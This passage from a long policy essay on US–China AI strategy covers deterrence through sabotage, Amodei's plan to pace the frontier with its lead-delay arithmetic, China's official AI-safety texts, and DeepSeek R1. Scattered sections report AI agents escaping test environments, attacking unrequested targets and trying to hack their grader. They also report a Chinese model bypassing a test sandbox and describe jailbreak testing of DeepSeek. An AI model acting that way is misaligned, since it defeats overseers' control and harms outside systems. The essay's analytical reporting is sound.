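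Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can monitor factories and buildings far more easily than research methods, and they would have longer to respond. But a state would have to give up much advanced AI, including many of its benefits, which makes his version of deterrence close to a ban backed by force. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier red lines if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, but they would enforce them through inspections.

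### Who has taken it up

Neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly adopted MAIM by late 2026, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's research centre, had urged American policymakers to do so. Covert sabotage might be happening. The strategy includes chip controls, but these began years before it, so support for them is not evidence of support for the rest.

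Hawks have mostly accepted the parts of the strategy they already supported. Wildeford and Delaney endorse nonproliferation and competitiveness, but warn that MAIM would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. Anthropic hopes that in 2028 the American lead will keep growing, but MAIM's supporters would expect China to start interfering in that situation.

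Among cooperation advocates, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are the most supportive of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They treat it as an alternative to racing, because it slows down both the United States and China. Most cooperation advocates, like Brundage and Werner, would rather begin with reassurance, and a standing threat to sabotage Chinese data centres would make that harder.

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American progress. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs each country's projects to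 stay vulnerable.

The choice affects how countries build data centres. Delaney suggests supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, while its opponents should want them hardened and training spread across many sites. He thinks both groups could support more research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

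## Slowing down while keeping a lead over China

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a different way to combine the two camps' demands. The United States would slow its own laboratories and protect its lead by denying China chips and access to American models. Unlike MAIM, the plan involves no threat of attack, but it works only if the lead is long enough for the United States to slow down and still stay ahead.

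### The employees' letter

The idea of pacing reached a wide audience on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for starting early because companies and then governments would have to cooperate, and without groundwork they would either fail or fall back on much worse methods.

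The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also supported the effort as a company, though it said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

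A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack had escaped from a test environment. Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In a post that same week, Amodei also urged Washington to withhold powerful chips from China and crack down on smuggling and large-scale distillation, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*. His September essay combined these hawkish demands with the slowdown in one plan.

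### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from the models of 2026.

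He wants to slow down now for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

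The evidence for the incident is better than the evidence for the acceleration, much of which companies hold privately. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If the estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its speed and still move as fast as it did in 2025.

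Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
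2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

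Amodei's demands about China in the essay are meant to stop it from catching up during a slowdown. He repeated his July demands on chips, smuggling and distillation, and also asked Washington to restrict China's remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. But he accepted, in a passage KPBS quoted, that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

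### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose China is *L* months behind the United States and keeps going at full speed, while the United States slows to a fraction *f* of full speed. Each month, China makes a full month's progress and the United States makes only *f* of a month's. The gap therefore shrinks by 1 − *f* each month, and the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. The United States also falls 1 − *f* months behind its original schedule each month. By the time China draws level, the total delay is

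(1 − *f*) × *L*/(1 − *f*) = *L*

The American speed cancels out. With a six-month lead, the results are as follows:

| US speed (*f*) | Months until China draws level | US progress in that time, in months at full speed | Delay gained, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete halt) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 |

A gentle slowdown can last for years, but it delays any given capability no more than a short halt would. If the United States builds something more than *L* months later than originally planned, China will build it first.

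A short lead is a serious problem for a plan that seeks an extra year or two. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, based on dozens of AI tests, puts it at six and a half months, which would cover about half of the shorter delay Amodei wants. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November sequel that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a 12-month lead would allow a delay of only one year, which would use up the whole lead.

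Hawks would not want to use up the whole lead, because if the two countries drew level just as AI became most dangerous, they would be in the close race that the lead was supposed to prevent. A government that wants to keep three months in reserve can use only *L* − 3 months, or three and a half on the 80,000 Hours estimate. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would just cover Amodei's year or two, leaving no reserve.

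Recursive self-improvement doesn't necessarily give the United States more time to slow down. If China follows the same accelerating path *L* months later, the gap in capability may become enormous, but China still reaches each level *L* months after the United States could have.

The delay can be longer if China moves more slowly. Let *g* be China's speed as a fraction of full American speed. If *g* is greater than the American speed, *f*, the delay is *L*(1 − *f*)/(*g* − *f*). With a six-month lead, an American speed of 0.5 and a Chinese speed of 0.75, the lead lasts two years and allows one year of delay. If China's speed also fell to 0.5, the lead would not shrink.

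Amodei's plan relies on chip controls to slow China in this way. But if the Asia Society's figures are right, China has narrowed the gap despite the existing controls. *g* would then have been above 1 in recent years, which would make the delay shorter than *L*. New controls would have to slow China considerably more than the existing ones have.

### If China is copying

A rival that learns mainly from the leader will slow down when the leader does. Suppose a share *c* of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and falls in proportion to American speed, while the rest is unaffected. If America slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed, China slows to *cf* + 1 − *c* of its own, and a lead of *L* months allows a total delay of *L*/(1 − *c*) months before China catches up. A six-month lead would allow a delay of 12 months if half of Chinese progress came from copying, and 24 months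 if three-quarters did. If all of it did, China would never catch up.

So Amodei's year or two is possible with a six-month lead only if copying accounts for between half and three-quarters of Chinese progress. Nobody has measured that share. Amodei said in July that distillation can bring China "within a few months" of the American frontier but not level with it or ahead. The 80,000 Hours analysis also argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, and notes that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power. Both claims make a slowdown look safer and weaken the common argument that America can't slow down because China will carry on.

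Stopping distillation would help more than relying on it. If half of Chinese progress came from distillation and the United States ended it, China would continue at half speed, and American laboratories could slow to half speed without losing any of their lead. This assumes that Chinese researchers would do nothing else with the time and chips they had used for distillation. They would more likely use both for their own research, perhaps less efficiently at first, so the benefit would be smaller.

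### Who agreed and who refused

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The competitors agreed to a striking extent, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman did not mention China in his reply, and Musk did not mention any policy in his.

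The plan also drew attention outside the AI industry. By 14 September, the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, had published its experts' assessments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy and summed up his view as "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

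Beijing objected to the other half of the plan. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook "packed with containment provisions". The commerce ministry treated the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, although Amodei is a private citizen and Trump was rejecting his main proposal.

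### Anthropic's first steps

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a proposed law. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would also block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

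Anthropic had already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, presents these steps as evidence that Amodei was now acting as well as talking. The steps were real, but Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more powerful models in November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," one of its product managers told CNBC.

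Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. A 90-day wait could use up half of that lead if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days, and a second wait would use up the rest. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a company could continue its research with older models.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is that America has other ways to restrain China, including three bills that Amodei supports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This argument is convincing for delays of a few weeks or months, but much less so for a year or two.

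### Whether the plan reconciles the camps

Some critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts warned Amodei's law would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Mowshowitz supports several of the proposals but considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

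Others distrust the people who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, made the more practical objection on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Without such a measure, a government could not know how much it had slowed or how much of its lead remained. Lambert still prefers pacing to a pause.

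Bauschard sees a contradiction between the clauses on China, which treat an American lead in AI as protection, and Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control. Amodei can answer that he wants to slow down because a lead protects nobody unless people can control the systems. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised the harder question of what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to computing power.

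For the first few months, the two sets of demands fit together well. Export controls help preserve the lead, and the slowdown uses it for safety, a commitment that earlier versions of the hawks' argument lacked. Cooperation advocates get some restraint without waiting for Beijing. The size of the lead limits this reconciliation to perhaps half a year.

A longer slowdown requires China to fall further behind or agree to slow down too. Tighter export controls might set China back but also make it less likely to agree. Amodei's November essay calls for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", rather than for easing them in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify. Beijing's main reason to agree would then be its own fear of losing control of AI. That might be enough for a hotline, but it is a weak basis for asking China to hold back its best laboratories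 while the United States tries to stay ahead.

Politicians can also adopt only half of the plan. By the end of November, the Trump administration had tightened chip licensing and refused a slowdown. The White House had encouraged something like embedded evaluators in an accord with AI companies, but no law limited how fast those companies could develop AI. Cooperation advocates who backed Amodei's plan for its slowdown might therefore help pass only the export controls.

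## Whether China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk

A slowdown that outlasts the American lead would work only if China slowed down too, which its leaders are unlikely to do unless they see a reason to. People tend to treat three separate questions about those leaders as one: whether they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, whether they are trying to reach AGI before the United States, and whether they would accept limits on what Chinese companies build.

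Whether China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk is a separate question from whether they will race to build AGI. The heads of several American laboratories believe the risk is real and compete anyway, and Chinese leaders could do the same. They could also have no fear of AI but stay out of the race because they lack the chips.

### What the Party and its regulators have written

Chinese officials publish a great deal about AI, and some of it matters much more than the rest. The Communist Party's leadership sets priorities for the whole state in its decisions, though often in only a phrase or two. Ministries and regulators turn those phrases into rules that companies must follow. Technical committees write guidance and standards, some of which later become compulsory. Xi Jinping uses speeches to tell officials what to care about. Commentaries by professors show how people with good connections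 interpret the official texts.

The Party's leadership first took up AI safety prominently in July 2024, at the Third Plenum, a meeting that set out its economic and social plans for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". In a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to that point. But the decision did not specify which risks it meant. It mentioned the goal alongside public dangers such as pandemics, while the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and international norms.

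Two months later, the standards committee TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. The framework had much less authority but was far more specific. It said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

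In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held its second study session on AI. According to the official account, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Officials learn from study sessions which subjects matter to the people who decide their careers, though the sessions don't make rules.

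Version 2.0 of the framework, whose contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes two additions related to catastrophic risk. The new version warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises keeping such material out of training data. It also adds principles that start with human control and suggest "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

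The framework isn't binding, but China tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that the standards finished by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which wouldn't help prevent a system from escaping human control.

The current five-year plan carries more weight than the framework because it guides ministries and local governments. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) highlights the priority the plan gives to "embodied AI", such as robots, and its call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. These priorities show what leaders want from AI but give little evidence of what they fear.

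In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry issued a more specific policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has also begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

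In July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since China began hosting it in 2018. He said that AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technological warning and emergency response systems (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows*). He had called for similar measures 15 months earlier. He repeated the point about human control at the White House on 24 September. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

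TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) ten days before that visit. The preface states that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and urges vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

These texts are good evidence that senior officials think loss of control is possible and worth planning for, but weaker evidence that any top leader fears human extinction. The references to survival come mostly from experts. For example, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that version 2.0 aims to protect humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. The regulator published his commentary on its own website, so it presumably did not object to the claim.

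### How China got a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

Concern in China began with a small group of scientists who were worried about catastrophic AI risk by the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms under which humans should always keep control of AI. Chinese scientists then joined international statements on extreme risks, and China signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, which mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm.

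The British and American institutes gave these experts something to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after Tegmark spoke. The Third Plenum's decision the next month encouraged them, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become that institute. In February 2025, a network that included many of these groups launched at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, so the government did not have to choose among them.

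Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Some of the people behind it are clearly worried. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xi sent Yao a letter that June, which Brakel took as a sign that people with such worries were gaining influence. But Singer and colleagues describe the letter as praise for Yao's scientific work, so it is weak evidence of what Xi thinks of Yao's warnings.

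CnAISDA can represent China abroad, serve as a contact for foreign institutes and advise the government. It does not appear able to test models itself, although several of its members test them. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

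Its founding document also differs slightly between English and Chinese. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human existence, while the Chinese version calls for early warning without mentioning thresholds. Both versions call for scientists and governments to agree on red lines.

Singer and colleagues think that the experts' concern is sincere but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The association's best chance of influence may be indirect, because its launch gave its members more standing in domestic debates about regulation.

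### The case for doubting the safety language

Despite the quotations above, sceptics can still doubt that fear of catastrophe drives Chinese policy, partly because safety language is useful in diplomacy. In the same part of his Shanghai speech that called for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). This is a familiar complaint about American export controls. He also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries and headquarters in Shanghai. In September the foreign ministry called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said the United Nations should have the main role in governing it, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). A UN-led system would give China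 more influence than one led by Washington.

The clearest example of this mixture is Framework 3.0, which lists supply chains cut by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, as the Korean news site OhmyNews points out. The framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easier to list supply chain disruptions alongside runaway AI.

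Safety rules also help the Party control its own population. Sheehan and Singer write that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. The 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require companies to carry out safety assessments meant mainly to keep such content out. Sheehan explains in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that officials are also increasingly worried about jobs and about how the public will react to the threat of losing them. An official who speaks of AI "risk" may therefore mean politically sensitive content or unemployment.

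Some senior figures have openly resisted restraint. Brakel, citing The Economist in 2024, named the science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, and Zhu Songchun, who directed a state-backed programme to develop AGI. Even framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority", although it gives development and safety equal weight in the same passage. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and actions.

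Chinese officials may also be worried about foreign AI. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That fear may well be sincere, but it would give China a reason to build stronger models of its own.

The diplomatic explanation fits some of the evidence badly. Both earlier versions of the framework came with English translations, but Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. Its drafters launched it at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than wait a week for the UN General Assembly. Version 3.0 also came out at cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), though the coming summit also gave it a foreign audience. Rules for AI agents are also of little use for impressing diplomats.

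The argument about domestic control can also support the opposite conclusion. A party that wants to control everything important in China has a strong reason to fear a system that nobody controls. Its motive might be to protect its own power rather than humanity, but it would still want AI to obey. It would not necessarily want to slow AI down, especially if it thinks good engineering and close supervision can keep systems obedient.

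### What Chinese laboratories do

Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers and policy experts now worry about AI safety, but says that laboratory practice hasn't kept up. It reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

That count measures disclosure, and a laboratory may test a model without publishing the results. Chinese companies must also register and test models under government rules. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes these rules as part of the world's most extensive AI regulations, though the early ones focused on information control. The lack of published results is still a problem because outsiders can't judge work they can't see, and it compares poorly with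 companies' promises. Singer and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments modelled on an international set. The 17 signatories and Anthropic's 13 laboratories aren't the same group, but signing commitments appears to have been more common than publishing test results.

Anthropic's other figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

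A gap that large is hard to dismiss, even though CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. Chan, who is not a hawk, also told Congress that CAISI and others had found Chinese models weaker in basic safety features. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 found that the model refused dangerous requests about weapons much less often than American models did. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards they have.

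But these tests measure how easily people can misuse a model. They provide little evidence of whether the model would escape human control, which is the danger that recent official texts emphasise. Chinese and American laboratories have both had failures of control. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their own test environment.

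China's leaders may be sincere about AI risk even though the country's laboratories have weak safety practices. American companies competed hard while their chief executives warned of extinction, and a Chinese start-up short of money and chips has even less to spend on tests that no regulator requires. But the weak practices do show that any concern in Beijing had not yet changed much of what companies did.

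### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when the State Council published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Hawks also cite later evidence. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state spending on AI and chips, and to the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate drones. Chhabra assumed in Senate testimony that the Party is trying to close the gap, and Helberg, of the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, said that China was racing towards AGI.

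In his House testimony, Chan denied that Chinese policymakers are aiming for AGI. He said they want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, science and government, and that this is the purpose of both the 2017 plan and the newer "AI Plus" programme. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but he thinks most of the industry cares more about cheap models, wide adoption and robots. He compares only one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, the drive to make chips domestically.

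Planned spending is consistent with his account. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion, but only about how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public". A secret programme is possible, but it would need many advanced chips, which China is short of. Zhu's programme shows that the Chinese state has paid for some work on AGI, though one programme falls far short of a national race.

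Sheehan is somewhere between the two groups. In July 2026 he wrote that both countries see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy and that this is driving an accelerating race to build the most powerful systems. But he expects each government to act on safety for its own protection, whatever the other does.

Much of this disagreement is about what "race" means. China is competing hard to lead in AI, but the public evidence suggests that AGI is not the goal of its national policy. Chan, whose testimony is the best source for that view, attributes China's choices partly to its shortage of chips and capital. This is the view's main weakness, because a government that avoids a race because it lacks chips and capital might enter one once it has them. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on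 how strong leaders thought the country's technology and economy were. China's present aims may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do with plenty of chips.

Hawks can also answer that Beijing's intentions matter less than what Chinese companies end up building. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so if American companies build AGI, Chinese companies may soon follow, even if Beijing never made it a goal. That is a fair reason to worry about Chinese AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that American speed would keep China from getting AGI. It also does not rule out that China would slow down if the United States did.

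### Whether concern would lead to limits

There is much less evidence on whether China would accept limits. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi spoke about human control of AI a few hours later, but neither he nor the foreign ministry has offered to cap training or hold back a model.

According to Outlook India, Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and try to contain its risks through standards, testing and state oversight. Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". An official who expects supervision to work has a reason to regulate AI agents but little reason to stop building them. Confidence in supervision may be the biggest obstacle for cooperation advocates, because it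 would remain even if every Chinese statement of concern were sincere.

Chinese experts who favour cooperation mostly propose modest steps. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) suggests better communication about serious incidents, joint discussions of safety testing and confidence-building measures on military AI. She says that Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from the two countries meet without formally representing their governments, already cover loss of control. She also asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. Someone who sincerely wanted cooperation would probably ask for this too, though a hawk will see it as a bargaining position.

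Official statements alone can't show whether China's leaders fear catastrophic AI risk, because a government that only wants to look responsible can easily publish AI safety frameworks. Actions that require the government to give something up would be better evidence.

| What to watch | Suggests concern | Suggests signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on dangerous capabilities | Compulsory tests, and delays for models that fail | More guidance that companies can ignore |
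| Escapes by Chinese models | Regulators investigate and tighten the rules | Officials discuss only American incidents |
| CnAISDA's resources | A budget and its own testers | Conference panels and little else |
| Talks with American officials | Detailed discussion of how to test for a danger | Promises on safety in return for chips |

The last row comes from Sheehan, who argues that American officials can't simply trust a Chinese assurance, but that a long conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. If Beijing treats safety only as something to trade for looser export controls, he thinks Washington should walk away. This test is useful but imperfect, because even a frightened government might ask for chips if it thought it could get them.

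Early signs on the first two rows are mildly encouraging. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the cyberspace regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. The compulsory standard for agents will be a better test than either statement. If it bars developers from the market unless they show they can stop an agent that resists, it will be hard to explain as diplomacy. A standard concerned mainly with data and political content would support the sceptics.

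## What DeepSeek R1 and later Chinese models showed

Much of the dispute depends on how long the United States can stay ahead of China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. R1 was an early test of each camp's expectations of Chinese laboratories.

### What people expected before R1

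DeepSeek R1 and later Chinese models are only a loose test of earlier expectations, because few people had put numbers on theirs. Amodei's October 2024 plan assumed that withholding chips would give democracies an advantage. Aschenbrenner expected less from withholding chips and thought China could steal the secrets it lacked. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI judged the United States to be ahead but didn't say by how many months.

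Cooperation advocates had written more about whether the lead could last than about its size. Katzke and Futerman doubted that the United States could keep a superintelligence project secret, and they expected the project's enormous data centres to make an agreement easier to monitor.

### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released a month earlier. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the source of the claim that DeepSeek had matched American AI for about $6 million.

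The figure covers one successful training run. It leaves out the price of the chips, salaries, experiments, failed attempts and the further training that turned V3 into R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. If those reports were right, the V3 run used about 4 percent of those chips.

The number of hours is believable, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated that training a model of V3's size on a suitable amount of text should take about 2.5 million hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips to train a model that performed no better. One reason for V3's efficiency is that it uses only a small part of its network for each word or word fragment it processes.

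DeepSeek first used V3 to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without showing it any worked solutions written by people, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this:

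1. It trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It rewarded the model for correct answers again, and now also for keeping to one language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects and trained on the result, about 800,000 samples in all.
4. It used a final round of rewards to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

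R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of American competition mathematics problems. It arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users, whereas DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training.

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, apparently because investors thought AI would now need fewer chips. Amodei called the fall "baffling".

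### Amodei's cost curve and its critics

Amodei argued that R1 strengthened the case for export controls. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. He also judged that V3 was behind American models developed about a year earlier, which would have taken about twice as much computing power to match. A cost eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train, so he concluded that V3 was at best on the usual trend. The difference, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction.

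He also argued that companies respond to lower costs by spending the same money or more on a smarter model, not by buying fewer chips. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027, AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. Smugglers might supply the few tens of thousands that had been enough for DeepSeek, but they couldn't supply millions.

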